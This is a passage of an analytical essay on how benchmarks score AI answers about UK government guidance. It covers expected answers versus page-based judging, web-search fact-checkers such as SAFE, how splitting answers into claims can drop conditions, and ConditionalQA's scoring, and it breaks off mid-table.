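Models have become much better at applying conditional rules since 2024. The clearest comparison uses RuleArena's 300 tax cases, which Xiao and Cai gave to three newer models in November 2026: Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT6 Luna and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. They found that 27 of the stored answers were wrong, corrected those answers and rescored the same replies.

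| Model | Tested by | Correct, original stored answers | Correct, after the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Zhou and colleagues | 4% | – |
| GPT-4o | Zhou and colleagues | 16% | – |
| o1-preview | Zhou and colleagues | 40% | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | Xiao and Cai | 65% | 73% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Xiao and Cai | 70% | 75% |
| GPT6 Luna | Xiao and Cai | 80% | 87% |

The older models had no worked example to follow, but adding one raised GPT-4o's score to only 21%. A tax return is also much harder than a typical question about official guidance, because it involves a long chain of calculations and one slip makes the final figure wrong.

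The three newer models did better still on 96 shorter tax questions, each answering between 87 and 91 correctly. But the scoring accepted any figure within about 10% of the stored answer, which would be far too loose for a page of fees and age limits.

The models did worst on ConditionalQA, the dataset most like questions about official guidance. It asks about policy documents, and a model must give the answer and any conditions attached to it. On 285 questions, Haiku 5.5 scored 59%, GPT6 Luna 48% and Gemma 4 31B 47% for the answers alone, not the conditions. These figures probably understate the models' ability, because scoring required an exact match with the stored answer and some stored answers are wrong. Luna and Gemma also lost marks for 24 and 53 replies respectively that were missing from the scored files, for example because they weren't in the required format.

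Results on DeonticBench are worse, partly because Dou, Brena and colleagues report scores only for subsets of hard cases. They ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice on every case, kept the cases with at least one failure and then removed the ambiguous ones by hand. The best score on the tax calculations was 44.4%, by o3, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way because that subset has only 35 cases. Since the cases were selected because models had failed them, the low scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in general.

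The way a model works through the rules can matter as much as which model it is. On the hard baggage cases, o3 scored 38% when it answered directly and 91% when it wrote a program after seeing some examples. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the rules in a searchable file instead of the prompt. GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% on the hard tax calculations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%. But the smaller open-weight Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, and all the open-weight models dropped to almost zero on baggage fees. Giving a weak judge model more tools could therefore make it less accurate.

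Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) go further in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* by taking most of the reasoning away from the model. Claude Opus 4.7 translates the policy into a logic program once. For each case, another model only extracts the facts, and ordinary software applies the rules. On RuleArena's baggage cases, this raised the score of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B from 38% to 100%. It also made the results less sensitive to wording. When the researchers rephrased the tax cases in six ways, every model that had the rules in its prompt scored zero, while the logic program's score stayed between 24% and 29%.

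With this method, as with expected answers, a mistake made once affects every case. Four quite different models each scored 31% on the original tax cases when they used the logic program, which suggests that the program limited their scores. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their programs have gaps.

### Does the worry about weak judges still hold?

It holds for a judge as small as the one in CitizenQuery-UK, Llama-3.1-8B. Nair and colleagues tested Granite-4.1 8B, a recent model of about the same size. With the rules in its prompt, it solved 1% of the baggage cases and none of the tax cases. A model like this might manage a simple page, but it isn't reliable enough to work out the answer from a complicated one. Majithia and colleagues chose Llama for its speed and accessibility, and they cite research in which models of similar size did well at checking facts. But that research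 was about FActScore's task, where the judge has no conditions to apply.

But the same evidence also raises doubts about the expected answers. Qwen 2.5 72B, which wrote them, solved 1% of Nair and colleagues' baggage cases and 2% of their tax cases. If those results ruled out using a model to judge conditional pages, they would also rule out using Qwen to write the expected answers.

Qwen's task was easier than this comparison implies. It could choose its own questions, and most gov.uk answers need no long calculation. Nair and colleagues also tested models on simple workplace rules, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs, and Qwen was right 96% of the time. Many gov.uk pages probably fall between these extremes, with rules that are simple individually but have to be combined correctly. Qwen's accuracy on such pages is unknown.

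Newer models make the objection to page-based scoring much weaker. A model that gets 87% of tax cases right should be able to work out that a 17-year-old doesn't pay £40. But that figure is for answering questions, not judging answers. The FACTS tests evaluate judges, but on documents that need little conditional reasoning. RuleArena and the other rule benchmarks test conditional reasoning but not judging, so none of these tests measures how often a judge correctly accepts or rejects claims about a conditional page.

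Judging could be easier than answering. A judge can reject "It costs £40" using only the asker's age and one rule, while a full answer also requires the rules on signatures, citizenship and how to apply. But a judge that has to check for omissions needs the whole answer too, so it loses this advantage.

Judging could also be harder, because the judge sees a reply that may be wrong. An experiment by Xiao and Cai shows how much this might matter. They gave the three newer models 69 problems about how much of a couple's property the law protects from creditors. All three models solved every problem from the rules alone. When the prompt also included intermediate amounts from the original benchmark, some of which were wrong, Haiku 5.5 solved 50, Luna 66 and Gemma 65. Relying on those amounts would change the final answer in 19 of the problems, and Haiku solved three of those.

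The prompt presented these amounts as steps already solved, so the models had less reason to check them than a judge has to check a reply. Still, Haiku failed on problems it could solve without them. A judge would be safer working out the answer before it sees the reply. Giving the judge a stored answer as well as the page carries a similar risk if that answer is wrong.

### When are expected answers cheaper?

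Majithia and colleagues also object that page-based scoring is computationally intensive. Whether this matters depends on how often the benchmark applies the conditions. Suppose the benchmark has N questions and M sets of replies, where one model tested in two settings counts as two sets. Let r be the cost of applying the conditions once, m the cost of comparing one reply with the result, and v the cost of having people check one expected answer.

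A page-based judge applies the conditions again for every reply:

Page-based cost = NM(r + m)

With expected answers, the benchmark applies them once per question and people check the result, but the judge still has to compare every reply:

Expected-answer cost = N(r + v) + NMm

The comparison costs are the same and cancel out. The difference is N[(M − 1)r − v], so expected answers are cheaper when

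M > 1 + v / r

The number of questions doesn't affect this threshold. What matters is how expensive human checking is compared with one application of the conditions.

Model prices vary and change often, so the costs here are based on round prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written. If the page has 2,500 tokens, the average for a FACTS document, and the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, r is $0.0075. For human checking, the figure is the $4 that Min and colleagues paid per biography in 2023, when their annotators earned $15 to $25 an hour. CitizenQuery-UK used 7,355 questions and scored each about 14.5 times. The costs in the table exclude the comparisons, which are the same for both methods.

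| | People check every expected answer | People check 100 expected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking cost per question (v) | $4.00 | $0.054 |
| Sets of replies needed before expected answers are cheaper | 535 | 9 |
| Cost with expected answers | $29,475 | $455 |
| Cost with page-based scoring | $800 | $800 |

If every expected answer is checked, scoring against expected answers would be cheaper than page-based scoring only for a benchmark that scored hundreds of models. If only a sample of 100 is checked, it is already cheaper at nine sets of replies. Reviewing the sample more thoroughly raises that threshold. In CitizenQuery-UK, three people each reviewed the same 100 pairs twice. If each of those 600 reviews cost $4, the threshold would rise to 45 sets, and page-based scoring would be cheaper at the benchmark's actual size.

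A more expensive judge shifts the result the other way. When Dou, Jurayj and colleagues let models search the rules, the strongest ones used roughly 100,000 tokens per case. At $1 per million tokens, r is about $0.10. Expected answers would then be cheaper starting at 41 sets of replies if all of them are checked, or at two sets if only a sample of 100 is checked.

At the first set of prices, though, applying the conditions again for each of the roughly 107,000 replies costs about $800, less than paying people to check 3% of the expected answers. The computing cost is therefore a weak reason to avoid page-based scoring. Majithia and colleagues' other reason, that every additional step could fail, is stronger.

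The two methods are also less distinct than the formulas suggest. If a page-based judge works out the answer for a 17-year-old and stores it for the next reply, it has created an expected answer. Without human checking, v is zero, and storing the answer saves money as soon as there are two sets of replies. It also holds every model to the same standard. A judge that works out the answer again each time could accept "It is free" from one model and reject it from another.

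## When does checking against the open web help?

Page-based scoring marks a true claim as unsupported if the page doesn't cover it, as with the claim that travel passes arrive within three weeks. A judge with a search engine can look for evidence elsewhere.

The best-known method of this kind is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024. CitizenQuery-UK rejects SAFE's use of the web but reuses its code for splitting replies into claims.

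### How SAFE checks an answer

A language model carries out each step:

1. It splits the reply into individual claims.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, so "It costs £40" becomes "The travel pass costs £40".
3. It discards claims that aren't relevant to the question.
4. It writes a series of Google queries for each remaining claim and collects the snippets from the results.
5. It decides whether the snippets support the claim.

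VentureBeat reports that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The DeepMind researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. SAFE also cost about a twentieth as much as the annotators. The claims came from Min and colleagues' biographies, which cost $4 each to check by hand, so SAFE's cost works out at about 20 cents per biography.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected to the DeepMind paper's description of this performance as "superhuman". He suggested it might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, when the proper comparison is with a professional fact-checker. The comparison is also uneven because Min and colleagues' annotators checked claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the whole web. If a claim was true but missing from Wikipedia, the annotators were right to call it unsupported and SAFE was right to accept it.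 Some of SAFE's 76 wins may therefore reflect the difference in sources rather than human mistakes.

Song and colleagues, who developed VERISCORE as an alternative, found that SAFE's third step sometimes discarded claims that it could have checked. SAFE also split sentences too finely. From one sentence about Longwood House, it extracted separate claims that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. Such overlap matters for F1@K, which assumes that a reply doesn't repeat facts, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*.

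### What later tests found

Web-based scoring is still used. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, uses VERISCORE with GPT-5 as its main measure. But the older methods do badly on difficult claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on 621 sentences from AI-written research reports. The checkers below all used GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy | Share of supported claims it accepted | Share of accepted claims that were supported | Cost per claim |
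|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERISCORE | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |

About 59% of the claims were supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would have been more accurate than SAFE or VERISCORE. Both rely on search snippets, but the evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a whole document. DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built, retrieves documents and runs follow-up queries about their details. Its accuracy rose to 87.2% with GPT-5.

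A fee or an age limit is usually easier to check than a scientific finding. But snippets can also mislead on official guidance, for example by showing a price and cutting off the exception in the next sentence.

More thorough checking is expensive. If each of CitizenQuery-UK's roughly 107,000 replies contained ten claims, DeepFact-Eval would cost about $1.2 million at $1.16 per claim, or $225,000 if it checked claims in groups of ten. Checking official guidance would probably take less reading than checking scientific papers, but both figures are far above the $800 estimated earlier for applying a page's conditions.

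Searching can also miss evidence that the benchmark already has. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked 293 claims with one small open-weight model. They first gave it small collections of passages that human annotators had selected as evidence, then the full collections. These held about 20 million Wikipedia passages or, for claims from the news and politics, archived web pages. With the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and letting the model plan its searches or search repeatedly didn't recover the loss. The archived pages are easier to search than the live web because they were collected for each claim. CitizenQuery-UK stores the address of the source page with every question, so a judge that searched for the answer would risk missing a page it could have been given.

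Human verdicts are an imperfect standard for these tests, even when they come from experts. VentureBeat argued that SAFE should be compared with experts, but Huang and colleagues found that specialists with PhD-level training were right on only 60.8% of hidden test claims from their own fields. After three rounds of reviewing evidence from AI checkers, they reached 90.9%. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checking claims in news answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of their disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard, such as how much evidence to require for a claim about what "most states" say.

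Instructions also affect the results. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on pairs of long factual answers. Judges with external checking tools agreed with the correct verdicts more often than human annotators did. But GPT-4o without tools also rose from 63% to 78% agreement with the correct verdicts when the researchers changed its instructions and how they read its verdict.

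### How a search confirms the wrong price

Answer B tells the 17-year-old that the travel pass costs £40. SAFE's second step replaces "it" with "the travel pass", but nothing prompts it to add the asker's age. The search then finds the official page, whose first sentence gives that price, and perhaps a few forum posts from adults who paid it. This evidence is genuine, so the judge accepts the claim. B's other two claims are also on the official page, so B's precision is 1.00.

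Answer A's precision falls to 0.75 if the judge rejects "The travel pass is free" because the forum posts contradict it. The better search engine might make that rejection more likely by finding more posts from people who paid £40.

Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) point out in *FACTREASONER* that most earlier checkers assume the texts they retrieve don't conflict. This is often reasonable for general facts. Of the 320 claims that Song and colleagues' annotators checked, only seven had a part that some search results supported and others contradicted. With conditional rules, though, two texts can seem to conflict because they are about different people.

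Marinescu and colleagues deal with conflicts by estimating the probability that a claim is true from all the texts together. In their example, one text supports a claim with 80% confidence, another contradicts it with 90% confidence, and each text has a 99% chance of being reliable. Starting from even odds, the supporting text multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 3.9 and the contradicting text multiplies them by 0.12:

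Odds = 3.9 × 0.12 ≈ 0.47, which is a probability of 0.32

The method rejects the claim. But if a second website repeats the supporting text in different words, the odds become 3.9 × 3.9 × 0.12 ≈ 1.8, a probability of 0.64, and the method accepts it. Setting the websites' reliability at 50% reduces this effect, but five such websites would still outweigh the one contradicting text. This calculation applies to the simpler versions of the method, which compare each text with the claim but not with the other texts, and it shows what can happen when a judge treats copies as independent evidence.

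Language models have a similar weakness. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. Someone could therefore try to plant a false rule by posting it in several places. Old rules can also be repeated without any bad intent, because websites copy an official page and don't update the copy when the rule changes.

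*MEDIAREF* (2026) notes that systems often accept retrieved evidence without question, even though it may be outdated, incomplete or deliberately deceptive, and proposes giving them background information about the publisher. This could help a judge distrust an anonymous forum, but it wouldn't help with a reputable newspaper article that gives only the adult price.

In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin, a researcher at the British consumer organisation Which?, describes similar mistakes in AI search tools. Which? put 40 questions to six tools in September 2025, and its experts assessed the 228 replies. The tools often failed to account for differences in rules between parts of the UK, especially on legal questions. Customers with slow broadband have the right to leave their contract without a penalty only if their provider has signed up to a voluntary code from Ofcom, the communications regulator,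 but Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI answered that they could leave any contract.

The tools also used poor sources. According to Which?, one relied on a three-year-old Reddit thread for advice on when to book flights, and two answered a question about tax refunds by linking to companies that charge high fees as well as to the free government service. In a separate test of savings advice, Which? found that ChatGPT used websites whose rates might be out of date. These tools are more than a year old and were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that searches the web has to deal with the same pages.

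### Is one official page the only authority?

Majithia and colleagues assume that only a government website has the authority to answer. This is mostly right about who sets the rules, but it is a less convincing reason to rely on a single page.

An official page can differ from the law it summarises. In spring 2020, gov.uk guidance told people to take one form of exercise a day, but the coronavirus regulations for England set no daily limit, although those for Wales did. A judge using the guidance would accept the false claim that the law allowed people in England to exercise only once a day.

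The rules that apply to a person may also be on another government's website. CitizenQuery-UK's personas live in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but all its expected answers come from gov.uk. A gov.uk page can show that a pregnant woman in Scotland isn't eligible for the Sure Start Maternity Grant, but a Scottish agency runs the payment that replaced it there. A reply that directs her to the Scottish payment is more useful than one that only rules out the grant, yet the gov.uk page may support little of the reply's information about how to apply.

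In England, each council designs its own scheme for reducing the council tax of working-age people on low incomes. A national page therefore can't show how much a particular household will save, and a judge would need the council's own rules to check a figure.

Other questions need several pages. Which? asked the AI tools in one question about a person's correct tax code and how to get a tax refund. These are different procedures, and guidance on one may not answer the question about the other. The broadband question needs Ofcom's code and a list of the providers that have signed it, and a general page on consumer rights may not include either.

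CitizenQuery-UK avoids many of these difficulties because Qwen wrote each question from a single page. The assumption that each question has one source page fits this dataset better than it fits the questions people actually ask. Even in the dataset, a model may add a correct fact from another official page, and the judge should mark that fact as unsupported if the expected answer leaves it out.

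In most of these cases, the missing authority is another official source: the regulations, the Scottish agency, the council or Ofcom. The open web is more useful for facts that no rule settles, such as how long people are actually waiting for their passes.

### Searching only official sites

A benchmark can add these sources by limiting its search to approved sites. Niwa and colleagues did something similar for Japanese claims. They compiled a list of 1,397 web domains, including those of national and local government, universities, newspapers and listed companies. For each claim, they took the top 30 Google results, discarded any from other domains, and kept up to ten pages. A British list for official guidance could be much narrower, covering gov.uk, the statute book, the devolved governments, councils and regulators.

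Approved sources don't always contain the answer. All but two of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' study had at least one page to check, but human annotators still couldn't settle 29.2% of the claims. The search also excluded PDFs, which would be a serious omission for councils that publish their schemes as PDFs.

A strong judge may be able to choose among official pages. When Niwa and colleagues replaced the one relevant page with extracts from up to ten pages, four of the six models they tested became significantly less accurate, but GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 lost almost no accuracy. The extracts always included the passage that the annotators had used, so this test doesn't show how accurate the models would be if the search missed it.

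An approved domain can also contain old guidance next to the current version. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges detect that a newer document has replaced the one cited. They did very well with a correct record of replacements. When entries were missing from the record, they caught markedly fewer replaced documents than with the texts alone. A judge may therefore treat the absence of a "withdrawn" notice as evidence that guidance is still in force.

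Restricting the search doesn't solve the problem with answer B either, because "The pass costs £40" is on the official page. The judge still has to apply the conditions. It could do this first, using only the source page, and reject the £40 price for the 17-year-old. It would then search other official sites only for claims that the page doesn't settle, such as the three-week delivery time.

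## What happens to a condition when an answer is split into claims?

Most of these methods split the reply into claims before judging it, whatever text they check it against. Splitting may remove a condition, so even a judge that applies conditions perfectly can score the reply wrongly.

### How a condition gets lost

Splitting an answer into claims lets a judge accept one part of a sentence and reject another. Min and colleagues designed their version for biographies, where dropping a detail usually does little harm. "She founded the company in 1993" becomes "She founded the company", which is less informative but still true. But dropping a rule's condition makes the statement stronger, so a true claim can become false. For example, "If you are under 18, a parent must sign the form" becomes "A parent must sign the form", which applies to everybody.

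Some splitting rules would remove conditions by design. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) splits a claim wherever it contains an adverbial clause (one that gives a time, reason or condition). It splits "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into a claim about the database and a claim about the website, both of which are true if the original sentence is true. But splitting the rule about signatures in the same way would produce "You are under 18" and "A parent must sign the form", neither of which the rule asserts.

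Most splitters are language models that follow examples. *MedScore* (2025), a method for checking medical answers, uses new examples because FActScore's came from biographies, which are structured differently from medical answers. CitizenQuery-UK reuses the splitting code from SAFE, and Song and colleagues report that SAFE kept FActScore's instructions almost unchanged. Unless Majithia and colleagues replaced the examples, CitizenQuery-UK's splitter is following examples from biographies when it splits answers about gov.uk.

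### Does splitting both texts cancel the loss?

Majithia and colleagues split the expected answer the same way as the reply and argue that this symmetry cancels any bias. Many expected answers have no conditions left to lose, because Qwen has already applied them for the persona. But some still contain a condition, like the passport answer that depends on whether the parent fears abduction.

Suppose the expected answer about the travel pass also keeps a condition. It now tells the 17-year-old to apply by post if they get a disability benefit and online if they don't, instead of assuming that they get none. Those two instructions, together with the free pass, the signature and the proof of address, make five facts, so K = 5. Three replies give the other three facts correctly and differ only in their instructions for applying.

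- Answer D: Apply by post if you get a disability benefit and online if you don't.
- Answer E: Apply by post.
- Answer F: Apply online if you get a disability benefit and by post if you don't.

D is right, E leaves out the condition and F reverses it. The table gives their F1@K scores with a judge that accepts a claim only if the expected facts support every part of it.

| Reply | Both texts keep their conditions | Only the expected answer loses them | Only the reply loses them | Both lose them |
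|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: right | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| E: no condition | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| F: backwards | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

If only the expected answer loses its conditions, E's instruction matches the stripped fact "Apply by post". E scores 0.89, although applying by post is the wrong process for anyone without a disability benefit. D, the correct answer, drops to 0.60 because the expected facts no longer mention the benefit, so the judge rejects both of D's conditional claims.

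If only the reply loses its conditions, D seems to tell everyone to apply both online and by post, and the judge rejects both instructions. The same can happen in page-based scoring, where the judge reads the whole page but reads the reply claim by claim. Answer C lists all six of the page's rules and had a precision of 1.00 with a judge that applies the conditions. Without its own conditions, C tells the 17-year-old to pay £40 and apply by post, and its precision falls to 0.67.

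Dropping the conditions from both texts corrects the count for D, which gets its full score back. But it also makes F's claims identical to D's, so F scores 1.00 too, and the benchmark gives the rule and its opposite the same score.

Even when the same splitter is used on a reply and the expected answer, it may drop a condition from one and keep it in the other. CitizenQuery-UK's splitter picks its examples by their similarity to the text it is splitting, so the two texts may get different examples. Wording could also matter, since a condition written as "Under-18s need a parent's signature" has no "if" clause to cut off.

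Splitting can also hide a mistake. Huang (2025) warns in *DecMetrics* that a reply's score is misleadingly high if the splitter turns a false statement, such as a wrong date of birth, into a true one. Dropping a wrong condition can have the same effect. "If you are under 25, a parent must sign the form" becomes "A parent must sign the form", which is correct for the 17-year-old.

Majithia and colleagues don't report whether conditions survived the splitting, so nobody knows how often their benchmark loses them.

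### Tests on conditional text

There seems to be no published test of splitting answers about official rules into claims. In the closest test, *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used 276 model-written medical answers that earlier researchers had split into 5,755 claims. Physicians had marked each claim true or false. Annotators regrouped the claims into 2,524 "snippets", merging those that a reader couldn't check separately. For example, one snippet joins the rule that clozapine is generally for patients who haven't responded to two earlier drugs with the claims about which types of drug those must be.

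Models then judged the separate claims and the snippets from memory. On the 225 snippets with a causal or conditional chain, GPT-5.4's F1 score for detecting false statements was 0.304 with separate claims and 0.387 with snippets. Iqbal and colleagues also rewrote the claims without grouping them, to test how much of the gain came from clearer wording, and this produced about a quarter of it. The snippets' score may also have been higher because a larger share of them were false.

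The benefit depends on the judge. For GPT-4o, the gain on these snippets shrank or reversed when it also had the question and the full answer. Llama-3.1-8B, the judge in CitizenQuery-UK, had an F1 of 0.24 on all the separate claims and 0.28 on the snippets people grouped, but only 0.20 to 0.21 on the snippets GPT-5.4 grouped. These differences could be due to chance, but they give little reason to expect that keeping conditions alone would fix a weak judge.

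The annotators also labelled whether each snippet was correct in general and whether it was correct for the patient in the question. The two labels differed for 4.9% of snippets. Annotators agreed with each other less on the patient label (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on the general one (0.66), so applying general medical knowledge to one patient is hard for people too.

A smaller check suggests that splitting rarely does serious damage. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking answers about animal health, examined 120 pieces of text and found problems, mostly minor, in how 11 were split. Correcting these problems changed the scores of the affected pieces by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. But five of the problems were small changes of meaning, and losing an age limit, though a small change in the text, would greatly affect some askers.

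### Keeping the condition in the claim

The simplest remedy is to define a claim to include its condition. VERISCORE's claims each describe a single event or state with "all necessary modifiers", and the judge accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part. "A parent must sign the form if the applicant is under 18" would be one claim. Human raters preferred VERISCORE's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons, but they were choosing the list with more verifiable content, not the one that preserved more conditions.

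VERISCORE ignores advice, so it might discard official guidance such as "Apply online" or even "A parent must sign the form". Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) found in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that VERISCORE's claims covered 56% of the verifiable information in a set of chatbot answers, compared with 87% for SAFE's.

Metropolitansky and Larson, who work at Microsoft, built a splitter called Claimify that adds missing context to claims in brackets. If a sentence is ambiguous and the surrounding text doesn't settle its meaning, Claimify leaves the sentence out. They also devised a way to test whether the context still missing from a claim matters:

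1. A model writes the fullest version of the claim that it can.
2. A fact-checking program searches for evidence on the original and the full version separately.
3. The program gives a verdict on each, and a difference suggests that the claim needed the missing context.

Although 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the text they came from, only about 80.5% passed this test. The verdicts differed for about another 12%. For the rest, the verdicts agreed, but the evidence for the original claim didn't support the full version. SAFE's claims passed 78% to 79% of the time, so by this measure a more careful splitter made only a small difference.

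The test is useful for rules because it shows whether the verdict on "A parent must sign the form" changes when the age limit is restored. But Metropolitansky and Larson require the full version to imply the original claim. Adding a date to an event meets this requirement, but adding "if the applicant is under 18" doesn't, because the longer sentence doesn't imply that everyone needs a signature. Using the test on conditional rules would mean dropping the requirement, since it would exclude the very conditions being tested. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) checks more directly whether a claim includes the qualifiers it depends on, such as conditions.

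Another option is to keep the claims separate but record how they fit together. *TRUST Agents* (2026), a system for checking news, stores the claims with a logical formula that can express "if P, then Q". The judge would still have to check the rule itself, not just its parts, because in ordinary logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. "If you are under 18, the pass costs £500" would therefore count as true for a 30-year-old.

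Keeping more context in a claim can also make mistakes harder to locate. If a judge rejects a long claim, the verdict alone doesn't show whether the amount or the condition was wrong. *Molecular Facts* (2024) reports that 1.7% to 9.6% of claims with added context contained more than they needed.

### Partial credit for a wrong condition

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) addresses this by storing conditions separately but attached to the statement they modify. A model turns each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, then adds any qualifiers. In the paper's example, the core statement is that France has a population of 64.5 million, and the qualifiers are the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments. The judge receives the whole fact but marks which parts are wrong.

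The core statement counts as one unit, as does each qualifier, and repeated units count only once. The score is the share of units that the judge accepts, so the claim about France would score two thirds if only the year were wrong.

Liu and colleagues compared this score with human scores for 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from FActScore. They also tested VERISCORE and RefChecker, an earlier method that uses the same three-part statements without qualifiers. The ranges below cover five judge models. The error is the average distance from the human score on a scale from 0 to 1.

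| Method | Correlation with human scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 0.89–0.91 | 0.079–0.085 |
| TriQua without partial credit | 0.88–0.90 | 0.092–0.101 |
| VERISCORE | 0.88–0.89 | 0.087–0.090 |
| RefChecker | 0.86–0.90 | 0.085–0.101 |

Partial credit reduced the error with every judge model. But the human scores are also shares of small, separate facts, so an answer with one wrong detail already gets partial credit. A method that counts similarly should match those scores more closely, whether or not that is the right way to score an answer. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that biographies may favour their method.

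Partial credit makes sense for many details in a biography. Someone who reads that an actor won a prize in 1994 instead of 1995 still learns that the actor won it. A wrong condition on a rule can leave the asker with nothing useful. If a reply says that the pass is free for anyone under 25, TriQua's formula gives it 0.5, because the free pass is right and the age limit is wrong. A 20-year-old who relies on the reply will expect a free pass and have to pay £40, but a 17-year-old will get the pass free. The score of 0.5 fits neither person, because the mistake makes the answer completely wrong for the 20-year-old and does the 17-year-old no harm.

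A better way to score the reply for the asker would be to apply the condition it states to them and check the result. The reply would get full credit on the 17-year-old's question and none on the 20-year-old's. A benchmark that did this would need askers on both sides of each age limit, since a wrong limit goes unnoticed if every asker is 17. Marking the parts separately would still help developers see whether a model tends to get amounts or conditions wrong.

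### Judging the answer whole

A judge can also read a statement without splitting it. Liu and colleagues tested this on CLEARFACTS, a collection of short claims paired with the evidence needed to check them. The figures are F1 scores for two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5, which did both the splitting and the judging.

| Method | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 86.2% | 87.6% |
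| TriQua | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| VERISCORE | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| RefChecker | 81.1% | 81.5% |

Splitting did worse mainly because a claim failed if the judge rejected any of its parts, so TriQua rejected more claims that were supported. An earlier study, *MiniCheck* (2024), also found no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting, which took two to four times as much computation.

CLEARFACTS resembles checking one rule against the page it came from. A complete reply is longer than one rule, and a single verdict on it wouldn't show which rule was wrong. Judges can also overlook errors in a whole reply, as the FACTS judges often did.

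A benchmark can avoid both problems by judging one rule at a time and keeping each rule with its condition. If it has to use smaller claims, it can show the judge the full reply beside each claim, and the full expected answer instead of a list of split facts. The judge could then see that answer F reverses the rule about disability benefits. The benchmark could still split the expected answer to set K.

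## Can a benchmark combine an expected answer with the page's conditions?

The 17-year-old's question about the travel pass is underdetermined, meaning it leaves out a fact that the page's answer depends on. The 17-year-old doesn't say whether they get a disability benefit, which determines how they should apply. An expected answer without the page's conditions assumes the missing fact, while a judge that has only the page must apply all the conditions itself.

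Several benchmarks take an approach between scoring against a fixed answer and scoring against the source page. Some store an answer that varies with the conditions, or accept a request for the missing fact as correct. Others keep a single expected answer but also give the judge other material, such as the source page or a list of optional facts.

### Expected answers with conditions attached

*ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) contains 3,427 questions about UK government policy, based on a corpus of 652 pages from the government's website. The question writers saw only a page's section headings and opening part. Each described a situation and asked a question about it, without knowing which facts the answer would depend on. Other workers then read the whole page and wrote the answers.

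In one example, Ann's husband has died and she asks whether she can get a Funeral Expenses Payment. The dataset stores two answers with their conditions, "yes" if she is arranging a funeral in the UK and "no" if another close relative of her husband is in work. The page also requires a particular relationship with the person who died, but Ann has already stated hers, so the dataset doesn't list it as a condition.

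An answer can be "yes" or "no", a short piece of text from the page, or "not answerable". A question can have several answers. A condition is a whole element of the page, such as a paragraph or bullet point. Of the 3,278 answerable questions, 803 have at least one answer with a condition.

The scoring compares each stored answer with one of the model's answers:

Score for one answer = match × F1 of the conditions

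The match is 1 if the two answers have the same wording and 0 otherwise. The F1 compares the page elements that the model chose as conditions with the stored ones. It is 1 if both lists are empty and 0 if only one is. A question's score is the average over its stored answers. If the model gives more answers than are stored, the score is multiplied by e^(1 − m/n), where m is the number of answers from the model and n is the number stored.

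Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a right answer with an unnecessary condition scores 0, just like a wrong answer. Most answers in the dataset have no conditions, so the formula favours models that never mention any. The best model in 2021 never mentioned any. Its overall score fell from 44.4% to 35.0% when conditions were counted, which hides how badly it handled them. On the questions with conditional answers, its score fell from 45.2% to 4.7%.

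People found the conditions difficult too. Their score on the same kind of question fell from 74.7% to 48.3%. But they had little training and answered only 80 questions, perhaps 20 of which had conditional answers.

#### The travel pass in this format

Suppose that each sentence of the travel pass page is a separate element. The stored answers for the 17-year-old would be:

- The pass is free.
- A parent must sign the form.
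- Send proof of address.
- Apply online. Condition: "If you get a disability benefit, apply by post instead."
- Apply by post. Condition: "If you get a disability benefit, apply by post instead."

The first three have no conditions because the asker's age and citizenship already settle them. The last two share a condition because the page has only one sentence about disability benefits. The table shows scores for the earlier replies, ignoring differences in wording.

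| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
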